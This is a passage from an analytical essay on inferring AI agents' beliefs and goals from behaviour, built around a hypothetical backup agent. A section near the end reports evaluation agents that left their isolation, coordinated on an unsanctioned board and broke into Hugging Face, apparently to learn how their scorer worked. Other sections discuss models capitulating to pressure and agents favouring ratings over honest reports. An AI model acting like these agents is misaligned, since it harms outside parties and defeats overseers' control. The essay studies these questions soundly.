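(1 − z) × L < 1, or z > 1 − 1/L

The threshold is 0.9 if L is 10 and 0.999 if L is 1,000. An agent with a z of 0.95 should delete the originals when L is 10 but make a second copy when L is 1,000, even though its belief is the same. The engineer therefore has to estimate z separately at each level of the stakes, for example by asking for a probability or offering a small side bet.

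| What the engineer changes | If the agent believes that the backup is complete | If the agent merely accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of losing the files | Its actions may change, but its estimated z stays the same | Its estimated z may fall when an error becomes expensive |
| The evidence, by adding a warning to the log | Its estimated z falls | Its estimated z may stay the same, for instance if a rule tells it to assume that copies succeed |

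The change in stakes must not also give the agent evidence about whether the copy succeeded. If the engineer says that the files are payroll records, the agent may reasonably infer that another program was using them and that the copy is more likely to have failed. Announcing a larger fine for lost files would raise the stakes with less risk of this.

Economists call the first row of the table prize independence. Yamin and colleagues tested a mild version of it by telling models that their stated probabilities would be scored under a rule that rewards honest estimates. For DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, the answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably more. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), small models acted against their stated beliefs, and those beliefs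 shifted once the prompt mentioned payoffs. By this test, small models' statements look more like acceptance than belief, or seem too unstable to count as either.

The same work trained small models to choose the action that best fits the probability they had stated independently. Such training can produce the pattern that the tests measure. A follower of Ryle need not see this as a problem, since a trained disposition is still a disposition. A representationalist would consider a pass weaker evidence of belief in such a model, because the training rewarded matching actions to stated probabilities.

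Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions also vary the payoffs while holding the case fixed, and a single value of z has to fit the answers at every payoff level. But the bets were in imaginary points, and the model only had to say whether it would recommend accepting them. An agent that can actually delete files provides a more serious test, as long as the engineer runs it on copies.

### Pressure without new evidence

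If someone believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain, an appeal to friendship should not change their mind. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used such appeals to look for core beliefs in language models, meaning commitments so central that giving them up would force a person to revise much else. Their five candidates were that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth is not flat and that 2 + 2 = 4.

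A conversation began with a false statement, such as "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", which the model rejected. The researchers then applied pressure without offering evidence about the statement. They might persuade the model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, or that its convictions were only statistical products of its training. They used each concession to challenge the original answer and chose their next move based on the model's reply. The model counted as capitulating if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

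Sokol and colleagues tested five commitments across eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, and found conversations that led the models to reverse or suspend them. Some newer models kept their commitments for longer and resisted moves that had worked on older ones. Sokol and colleagues take the reversals and suspensions as evidence that the five commitments were not core beliefs under the tested conditions, but they do not conclude that the models have no core beliefs.

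The method searches for a path to capitulation, so it does not show how often an ordinary conversation would end this way. It also doesn't show that the models would give up "2 + 2 = 4" as easily as a trivial fact. Capitulation concerns only what the model says about the statement, so in some cases the model may be accepting it for the sake of the conversation. In one example, GPT-4o called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was fake but did not assert that it was. Ryle would have looked at a wider range of behaviour. If a model has just agreed that Barcelona is Spain's capital but still sends a traveller to Madrid to visit the Spanish parliament, its agreement was probably only verbal.

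Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, explain why some beliefs may give way sooner than others. A model might assign the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also regard "Oslo is in Sweden" as a live possibility. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. The researchers define the stability of a belief as:

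stability = (number of other statements that leave the belief above its threshold when the model takes them as given) / (number of other statements considered)

The other statements are all those in the test that the model does not disbelieve. If a belief survives 176 out of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.88. The typical average stability was 0.88 for statements about city locations and 0.71 for medical statements.

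Dies and colleagues obtained these values from probes in 12 models, so measuring stability their way requires access to activations. They checked the measure against outputs by challenging the models in conversation. In 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more on average than more stable ones with similar initial probabilities. This gives some support to the probes and suggests that how a belief fits with others partly predicts whether a model will give way under pressure, so giving way is not merely a matter of politeness. An administrator without access to activations could try a rough version of the test by asking the agent whether the backup is complete if the log is a day old, if the disk is nearly full, and so on.

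### Model, instance or persona

If a user pressures a model into saying that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, a new conversation still starts with the same weights and without that pressure. It is therefore unclear what has lost the belief that Madrid is the capital. The candidates philosophers discuss include the model, an instance with its particular text, and a persona, which is a character the model may adopt in many conversations.

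Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question experimentally. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 a case and had each model reason about it in words five times, without asking for a number. They then asked how probable the unknown was, sampling five separate answers from the end of each piece of reasoning. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model in each domain. If only the weights and the case mattered, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning.

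Stated probabilities for a given case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning, and about half of their variance was associated with differences in that reasoning. In an invented example, one line of reasoning about a patient might lead to answers around 20 per cent and another to answers around 35 per cent, with some scatter around each. The one-half figure is a share of the variation within a case, so it does not measure how large that variation was. If all 25 answers lay between 19 and 21 per cent, half of the variance would have no practical importance.

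In a further comparison, the researchers predicted a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and the reverse. The two answers followed either the same piece of reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions still had some value when the reasoning differed, which suggests that instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs. They were usually better, and sometimes much better, when the reasoning was the same, so differences in reasoning can matter. The researchers tested only two models, neither of them among the strongest available.

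*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from different conversations often break basic rules, for example by failing to add up to 1, whereas stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. A person whose beliefs on Monday contradict those on Tuesday has changed their mind or is confused, but two conversations with a language model may involve two instances that reasoned differently. Even a single instance is not perfectly stable. *From Drift to Coherence* found that when a model answered the same question repeatedly in sequence, its probabilities drifted at first, perhaps because each answer became part of the text the next one was based on.

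Personas raise a different problem. Suppose a user asks a model to play a ship's captain who is certain that the Earth is flat. A capable model might assign a high probability to the Earth being flat, accept every bet on it and plan its voyages accordingly, so one value of z would fit all its answers. The same weights would produce the opposite answers without the instruction. One could say that the captain believes the Earth is flat, or that the model is pretending to believe it. An engineer can test how far the answers depend on the role by asking the model to drop it and assess the same evidence. If several conversations with the same persona agree with one another and differ from those without it, attributing beliefs to the persona is useful, at least for prediction.

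The administrator can test a general opinion, such as "copies made with this program usually succeed", in a new conversation. To find out whether the instance that cleared the server believed its message, she should restore the full text up to that point, including the reasoning, and then ask her questions. A new instance that reads only the log might reach a different answer.

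## Inferring a model's goals from what it does

Suppose the restored instance reports an 80 per cent chance that the first copy is complete, and the administrator's other tests support that figure. She still doesn't know why it made a second copy. It may have valued the files too highly to accept a 20 per cent risk, or it may have been following a rule about duplicates that applied whatever the risk. Goals are harder to infer than beliefs because an observer usually has to work them out from choices, which also depend on beliefs.

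### Odds and values

Suppose a second copy wastes C units of effort if the first was sound. If the first had failed, the second saves B units after covering its own cost. If q is the agent's probability that the first copy failed, then copying again is better on average when:

q × B > (1 − q) × C

Dividing both sides by (1 − q) × C gives:

(q / (1 − q)) × (B / C) > 1

The first factor is the odds that the copy failed, and the second is the relative value of making another. Only their product affects the choice, so two agents with different beliefs and different goals can behave identically.

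| | Confident agent that values the files highly | Doubtful agent that values them less |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first copy failed | 20% | 50% |
| Odds that it failed | 0.25 | 1 |
| Relative value of a second copy | 5 | 1.25 |
| Odds × relative value | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The same product after reassuring evidence | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Both agents make a second copy at first. The engineer then adds a line to the log that is half as likely to appear after a failed copy as after a sound one. By Bayes' rule, this halves each agent's odds that the copy failed, so both now delete the originals. Any other evidence that the two agents interpret alike also changes both products by the same factor, so varying such evidence never makes them act differently, and neither does doubling the value of the files.

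The engineer has to establish one of the two factors separately. She could tell the agent that this copying program fails one time in five. If the agent accepts that figure, its odds of failure are 0.25, and making a second copy then shows that it values the copy at more than four times the cost.

An observer can presume, without observing its behaviour, that a capable model believes most of the obvious truths about files and disks, but she can't infer what it wants from those truths. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, contrast language models with animals. Given any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, an observer can often predict the third. Animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so a biologist can assume one of these goals and infer what the animal believes from what it does. Nobody has a comparable list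 for language models, so the observer often has to infer both the belief and the goal from the action alone.

Goals also form chains. An agent might copy files to keep them safe, keep them safe to satisfy the administrator, and satisfy her to get a good rating. Its behaviour may be the same at every step whether its final goal is safe files or a good rating, until the two goals require different actions.

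### Fixing the payoffs by instruction

Smolin and Wilder avoided having two unknowns by telling the models what each outcome was worth. They stated the same payoffs in three ways, as rules, error costs and bets, so an agent that maximises expected value should make the same choice each time. If a model does so, it is probably applying the payoffs rather than reacting to a word such as "bet".

Among the three models with plotted thresholds, GPT-5.6 Terra had thresholds closest to the instructed values, while those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B depended more on the framing. For the most capable models, a single equation with the instructed thresholds accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in answers to unfamiliar framings and subjects.

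Fixing the payoffs in some questions can also reveal a model's priorities in questions that don't state them. One of the 16 questions asked whether to screen the patient but gave no payoffs. Suppose the engineer estimates the model's degree of belief from the other questions and finds that it starts to recommend screening when that belief reaches 20 per cent. The odds at that point are 0.25, so the model treats a missed patient as four times as bad as an unnecessary test.

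This inference assumes that the model is neutral about risk. If the model weighs a lost point twice as heavily as a gained one, its threshold for accepting a 2-point bet rises from one third to one half. An engineer who assumes neutrality will then underestimate the model's degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder mention that risk aversion may explain the models' caution about bets.

The inference also assumes that the model adopts the imaginary points as its goal. A model whose main goal is to seem careful might refuse a good bet because gambling looks reckless. Even if a model complies perfectly, these experiments measure how well it pursues a goal that someone has given it, and show much less about what it would pursue without one. Similarly, an accountant can maximise a client's profit without caring about it, and her work for the client doesn't show what she would do with her own money.

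### When the agent may be irrational

The calculations so far assume that the agent chooses sensibly given its beliefs and goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which machines learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to any agent.

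Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which gives an action for every situation. All of the agent's skill, bias and foolishness are in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so observing more behaviour would add no information.

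Suppose the backup agent's policy is to copy the files again after a warning and otherwise to delete the originals. At least four accounts fit:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To keep the files safe without wasting effort | It chooses the best means |
| To lose the files and waste effort | It chooses the worst means |
| To copy after warnings and delete otherwise, for no further reason | It chooses whatever is most rewarding at once |
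| Nothing | It follows the policy regardless of its goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one step, because a planner can ignore the reward function, as in the last row, and always produce the same policy.

A scientist would normally choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any correct account must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy. The accounts in the last two rows add only a few lines to that description, so they are about as short as possible. A realistic account of a person's values and biases will be longer. The account in the second row is about as simple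 as the one in the first, because reversing both the goal and the planning takes only two minus signs.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that their conclusion holds for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about the goal or the planner that no observation can supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree when they judge someone to be irrational.

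Prediction can help us choose between accounts of an agent's goals when simplicity can't. Real observers see only part of a policy. Someone who thinks the agent wants to keep the files safe can predict that it will copy them again if the disk starts to make errors, even if she has never seen this happen. She can't predict this by assuming that the agent's goal is to do exactly what it does, because she has to see the behaviour before she can specify that goal. The assumption that the agent wants nothing has the same problem.

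An agent that wants to lose files and always chooses the worst means will behave, in every situation, like a competent agent that wants to save them. To rule out such an agent, we have to assume competence. Interpretationists build this assumption into their theory by treating the system as rational. A moderate behaviourist can make the attribution conditional by saying that if the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants, it wants the files to survive.

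### Tests of purpose

Psychologists recognised purposes in behaviour long before anyone wrote a reward function. In 1890 William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. Filings blocked by a card press against it, whereas Romeo finds a way round or over a wall to reach Juliet. Edward Tolman wrote in 1932 that behaviour is purposive if it persists until it reaches an end and the animal learns better ways of getting there. He thought observers could see purpose in the behaviour itself, without asking what the animal felt.

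For the backup agent, this suggests three tests. The engineer can make the second copy fail and see whether the agent tries again, but persistence alone is weak evidence, since a faulty program may repeat one command forever. She can fill the disk and see whether the agent finds another or compresses the files. Changing methods is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the agent's goal is to protect the files or to obey a rule about duplicates. To distinguish these, she can remove the point of copying, for example by telling the agent that the files are worthless test data. An agent whose only goal is to protect the files should then stop, while one whose goal is to obey the rule should continue.

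The philosopher Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a goal is genuine only if it brings together a range of behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. He calls this the unity condition. He denies that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit, because a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 explains everything it does. A hungry animal that runs, digs, climbs or waits in silence, depending on what it senses, probably meets the condition. A chameleon doesn't if its tongue shoots out because of one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement. Bennett allows intermediate cases.

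If the agent makes a second copy only when the word "WARNING" appears in the log, it resembles the chameleon. If it also makes one after an unusually short copying time, a mismatch in file sizes or a colleague's remark about a faulty cable, the word alone can't explain the pattern. The only thing these cues have in common is that they are evidence of a failed copy.

Even if the calculation that produces every token of a language model's output counts as a single mechanism, it isn't a rival explanation of what the cases of the agent protecting files have in common. The same calculation also produces the model's poems and recipes, so it doesn't distinguish those cases from others.

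The condition can also help us judge whether a goal concerns other minds. A monkey might give a leopard cry to make other monkeys climb trees, or to make them believe that a leopard is near. If it sometimes calls when it can see that the others are already in trees, getting them to climb can't be its goal every time. Bennett would accept the goal about belief only if it covers a range of cases that no simpler goal does.

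Researchers have begun to make such tests quantitative. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues measured persistence by giving software agents a goal and then exposing them to competing objectives. Their best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some degree.

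Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also in 2025, tried to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. They gave language models tasks with toy blocks and used smaller subtasks to estimate what each model was capable of. Their measure of goal-directedness is essentially:

(actual result − random result) / (result within the model's ability − random result)

Suppose random choices produce towers that average 10 centimetres, and a model that can build a 30-centimetre tower builds one of 25. Its score is (25 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.75. Everitt and colleagues found that most models didn't fully use their abilities, that their goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and that encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. Developers have since released more capable models, so the measures are of more lasting interest than the results. Both experiments, like the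 bets, used goals that the researchers had supplied.

### What a chatbot might want

Interpretationists have also asked what a chatbot wants when nobody specifies the payoffs, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman do in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). An interpretationist would find out what ChatGPT wants by comparing the predictions that different goals yield.

This standard counts against some popular answers, such as the view that a language model's only goal is to predict the next word. An observer can't use that goal to predict anything about a reply until she knows which words are likely. If she assumes the goal is to be helpful, she can predict that a chatbot will correct a user's spelling in a job application, even if she can't guess the wording.

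In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) adopts a similar standard in order to be as generous to the models as possible. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac, and it said that he had married in Berdychiv. It then denied that he had been in Rome on his wedding day, and advised a fan to visit Berdychiv if she wanted to see where he had married. Frankish argues that we could predict these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married there. By this standard, models have millions of beliefs.

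Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" ("conative" means having to do with desire). He thinks they have just one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and must reply as a cooperative human speaker would, which generally means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. On this view, a model that says Balzac married in Berdychiv isn't trying to inform anyone, just as a chess computer isn't trying to enjoy itself.

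One of his reasons is that people want to communicate because they have needs others can help meet, whereas a language model has no needs. This reason is inconclusive, since a model doesn't need to play games either. His appeal to parsimony is more convincing. If the wish to play the game predicts every reply that the wish to inform would predict, an observer has no reason to attribute the wish to inform as well.

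Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, discuss a case where conversation might support a richer attribution. They argue that a model's text can inherit its meaning from human writing, as a photocopy does. But a model can invent a name for something new. If the backup agent creates a folder, calls it "Heron" and uses the name consistently, no earlier author used "Heron" to mean that folder. They think such cases could be explained if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. Frankish could treat the new name as another move in the game.

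Smith and colleagues explain why conversation alone rarely decides between such views. The most convincing evidence that a person is deceiving someone is an action that contradicts what they say. A model that only converses has no strong distinction between statements and actions, because all it does is write replies. If it contradicts itself, an observer has no obvious reason to treat either statement as revealing what it believes. Smolin and Wilder's imaginary bets have the same problem.

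Frankish credits people with more desires than a wish to chat because their words are connected with a great deal of other behaviour. This is also partly true of agents that run commands, such as the backup agent, unlike models that only chat. If the administrator doesn't open its message, the agent might send another, telephone her deputy and delay the deletion until someone replies. The desire to inform her then explains behaviour that the chat game doesn't cover.

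Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give the real example of Smallville, a town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated in 2023 with agents that ran on GPT-3.5. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little besides the goal of throwing a party would unify so many separate conversations.

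Here the goal was written in the text that the agent's software fed to the model, so an engineer could delete it and see whether the invitations stopped. If they did, that would confirm that the goal explained the invitations, but it wouldn't show whether the agent wanted a party or was playing the part of someone who did.

### Training history instead of goals

Skinner would have advised the engineer to study what training rewarded, since he thought inner causes explained nothing beyond what an organism's history already explained. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) quotes a passage in which he wrote that psychologists must for now be content with a person's genetic and environmental histories. The advice seems well suited to language models, because their developers choose the training text and the rewards. The engineer could say that training rewarded the agent when files survived,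 instead of saying that the agent wants to keep files safe.

Glukhov sees the same idea in the 2021 hypothesis by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues distinguished their view from behaviourism because their agents can have internal states. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accept such states but treat them as secondary. He also criticises their example of a kitchen robot, which must supposedly learn perception, language and social skills to maximise cleanliness. The robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, so a reward doesn't determine how an agent will get it.

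The problem remains when the reward is exactly what the developers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent on a video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so the training history fitted both "get the coin" and "reach the end". When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

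Behaviourists knew of similar cases. In 1961 George Reynolds rewarded two pigeons for pecking at a white triangle on a red background. When he later showed them the triangle and the red background separately, one pigeon pecked mainly at the triangle and the other mainly at the red. Skinner could say that the birds differed in their genes and earlier experience, but that would explain the result only after Reynolds had discovered it.

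Language models make the comparison cleaner because researchers can repeat the training. In 2020 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and some random starting weights. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, they scored between 0 and 66.2 per cent.

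A strict follower of Skinner could count the order of the examples as history and the starting weights as a kind of inheritance. With both included, the history determines the trained model, apart from small rounding differences. But to find out from that record how the model behaves, an engineer has to repeat the training and test the result, which means studying the model's present dispositions. A goal is a short description of some of those dispositions, and two models can have different goals even when a summary of their training would be the same.

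The training history is still useful for deciding which goals to test. If training rewarded the backup agent only when files survived and the administrator rated its report highly, the engineer should look for a case where one could happen without the other, such as a failed copy that the administrator won't notice. An agent that protects files will report the failure or copy them again, but one that seeks a good rating may do neither.

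Someone who infers a model's goal from its training may also choose one at the wrong level. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a language model wants to reduce its training loss (the measure of error that training minimises) to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution favoured animals that passed on their genes, but a hungry fox is trying to catch a rabbit rather than maximise its fitness.

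### The motive for the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

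METR based this judgement on the agents' messages and reasoning as well as their actions. Text that agents write while working is better evidence than explanations they give afterwards, and agents that wanted help from one another had a reason to describe their aims accurately. An investigator could also compare what the agents wrote with what they did, which nobody can do for a model that only converses.

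But the 700 agents' accounts are not independent evidence, because the agents could read one another's messages. An aim that one agent stated early on may have spread as others repeated it. Their written reasoning may also have left out something that influenced them, as Claude's and DeepSeek's often did when researchers planted hints.

The attack also does not show how much the agents valued information about the scorer. An agent that believed the evaluation permitted the attack might have joined in even if it cared only slightly about that information, whereas an agent that expected serious harm would have needed a much stronger motive. The attack is compatible with both, just as the second copy was compatible with either a small doubt about valuable files or a large doubt about less valuable ones.

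The evidence also doesn't settle what further goal, if any, understanding the scorer served. An agent might try to understand a scorer because it wants a high score, because it is trying to follow its instructions and is unsure what they require, or because it is simply disposed to investigate whatever is evaluating it. The messages could contain statements that favour one of these explanations, but the same doubts would apply to those statements.

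Further tests could narrow the possibilities, provided that the engineers ran them on an isolated copy of the evaluation with a simulated target. If METR is right about the motive, far fewer agents should attack when given a full description of the scorer at the start. This test wouldn't distinguish agents that wanted to understand the scorer from agents that wanted a high score, because the description would help both. In another set of runs, the engineers could withhold the description and tell the agents that nobody would use the scores. Agents that believed this and cared only about their scores should lose interest in the scorer, while agents disposed to investigate it should carry on.

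## When the same behaviour has different causes

Telling the agents that nobody will use their scores is a useful test only if they believe it. An agent that suspects a trick may ignore the scorer to appear indifferent, and it will then look just like an agent that never cared. Philosophers described similar cases long before anyone could build such an agent, some in which a mental state never shows in behaviour and others in which the usual behaviour occurs without it.

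### Pain without behaviour, and behaviour without pain

Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, scream or sweat, and they mention their pain only in pleasant, even voices. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone else, but they hide it by great effort of will because their ideology demands it.

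A behaviourist might answer that the super-spartans' children still cry, and that only this entitles us to speak of pain in the community. Putnam therefore supposed that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing the adults' beliefs. A behaviourist could still point to what the super-spartans say about their pain, so Putnam added "super-super-spartans", who never admit to pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream and disgrace his family if the pain lasts another minute, but nothing he says or does reveals it.

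These cases are meant to refute the claim that behaviour is necessary for pain. By the 1960s few philosophers still hoped to translate all talk of pain into talk of behaviour, but many thought the meaning of "pain" guaranteed a looser connection, for instance that people in pain normally wince or complain. If super-super-spartans are possible, there is no such guarantee. Putnam concluded that pain produces behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and ideology.

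In the reverse case, a perfect pretender feels no pain but wants so strongly to appear in pain that he groans and limps whenever a person in pain would. If he is possible, behaviour is not sufficient for pain either.

The best behaviourist reply is that dispositions include what someone would do in conditions that nobody has tested. A paralysed woman who wants to move would move if she could, and a behaviourist can describe in physical terms what prevents her. Similarly, the pretender would stop groaning if he no longer wanted to deceive anyone. Putnam himself described a super-spartan who converts to our ideology, starts to show pain in the normal way, and reports that his earlier pains were just as intense. Putnam thought it absurd that our right to attribute pain to the other super-spartans should depend on this one convert. But a behaviourist doesn't need an actual convert, because the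 super-spartans can be disposed to show pain if converted even if none ever is, just as glass is brittle even if nobody breaks it.

The reply relies on a change of ideology, which is a mental change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a behaviourist who mentions it has given up defining pain by physical movements alone. The article adds that Ryle, Tolman and Hull never required such a definition, since they allowed mental terms to depend on one another. Ryle could also have pointed out that the super-super-spartan complains silently, since he thought people are disposed to speak silently as well as to do other things.

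Putnam thought that scientists could find evidence of the hidden pain by examining the brains of super-super-spartans. This was his reply to behaviourists who would call his story untestable because nobody could tell a super-super-spartan from someone who has never felt pain. He agreed that nobody could do so from overt behaviour alone. An electrical spike like the one that accompanies pain in other people would be weak evidence, since these brains might work differently. He therefore imagined scientists discovering brain waves that a simple code turns into coherent English, and that match what ordinary people say they are thinking. If the same code turned a super-super-spartan's waves into complaints about pain, chance would not plausibly explain the match. Astronomers similarly infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium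 there.

Evidence from decoded brain waves can also be overturned. Putnam imagined a second set of waves that decode into gloating about how well the first set misled the scientists. A moderate behaviourist can accept this, because brain waves are public evidence that several observers can record and decode. The super-super-spartans are a problem for people who define pain by behaviour, and for people who refuse to consider any public evidence besides behaviour.

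### A machine with every answer stored

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, thought these examples left one behaviourist claim unrefuted. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block therefore gave the strongest version of the claim he could, which defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" instead of "disposition" so that the definition would include people who are paralysed or who prefer to seem stupid.

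Block then described a machine that meets the definition. People could type a vast but finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. A team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as his imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way for the hour.

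Block said that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other board. Both games look brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the man can play chess. Block concluded that behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence, because how a system produces it also matters. He was happy to count Martians with mental processes very different from ours as intelligent, but held that some processes, such as looking up stored replies, don't amount to intelligence.

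An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of strings is then:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to build Block's machine. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist is defining intelligence, and a definition must hold in every possible case. He answered the complaint that his machine works only for tests of limited length by pointing out that people die, so no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years either.

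Block's reply succeeds against a definition, but a moderate behaviourist isn't offering one. She asks which explanation of an actual system the evidence supports, and she can reject the stored table because the system doesn't have enough memory to hold it. Block argued that behaviourists who exclude such machines by adding a condition about how the system searches for its replies have conceded his point, since they are now talking about internal processing. A moderate behaviourist can happily concede it, because the amount of memory in a machine is a public fact.

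The same reasoning applies to language models. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is less than one bit for each of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences. It can't store a separate reply even to every possible opening remark, so it must use the same weights for many different prompts.

But the backup agent might store some replies and improvise the rest. Block suggested a smaller machine that would combine a limited stock of conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Any remark about the user's father, for example, produced a stock question about fathers. If the agent works like this, it should do well on familiar jobs and make odd mistakes on unfamiliar ones, which an engineer can check from its outputs.

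### Learning from what believers wrote

Most people who have written "The backup is complete" believed it. A language model that learned from their text might produce the sentence without believing it, much as Block's machine produces Aunt Bertha's remarks without having her intelligence.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss a riddle that seems to confirm this suspicion. A father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon who is about to operate on the boy says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. They seem to have recognised the riddle and repeated the stored answer.

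People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, but we don't conclude that they can't reason. Other failures have little to do with reasoning. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", largely because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than ten separate letters. A single failure may therefore show only that the system took a shortcut on that occasion or had trouble with the input. Failures are stronger evidence that the system lacks a belief if they appear whenever the belief should make a difference.

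A more general argument is that facts about how a model was trained, or how it works, undermine any attribution of belief to it, however well it behaves. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish four versions of this argument, and the table shows how each applies to the backup agent.

| | Belief adds nothing to the explanation | Something that belief requires is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about training | It learned to write such messages from human text | It never learned language by sharing thoughts with a listener |
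| Facts about mechanism | It is only predicting the next token | It is only multiplying numbers, without a body |

The arguments in the middle column work only if the other explanation competes with belief, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better explanation. Explanations at different levels often don't compete. A neuroscientist can describe the cells that move a woman's arm without denying that she reached for her umbrella because she expected rain. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) makes the same point by citing the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that one can describe an information-processing system by its purpose, its procedure or its physical parts, and that understanding it fully requires all three.

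The fact that a model was trained to predict text doesn't clearly rule out that it has beliefs. To predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small problem in logic or imitate someone who did. Training on many such sentences might teach it to reason, but knowing that it was trained this way isn't enough to tell whether it does.

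Even where the explanations compete, the simpler one is preferable only if it explains as much. "It learned this from human text" fits anything the agent might write, so it doesn't help us predict particular behaviour the way attributing a belief does.

The arguments in the right-hand column assume that belief requires a certain upbringing or a body, and that the model lacks whatever these would have provided. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that cognitive scientists still disagree about what belief requires. It is also hard to prove that a model didn't acquire some ability, such as modelling what its readers think, while learning to predict their words. I think these replies are right, but they only answer these arguments and don't show that any model has beliefs.

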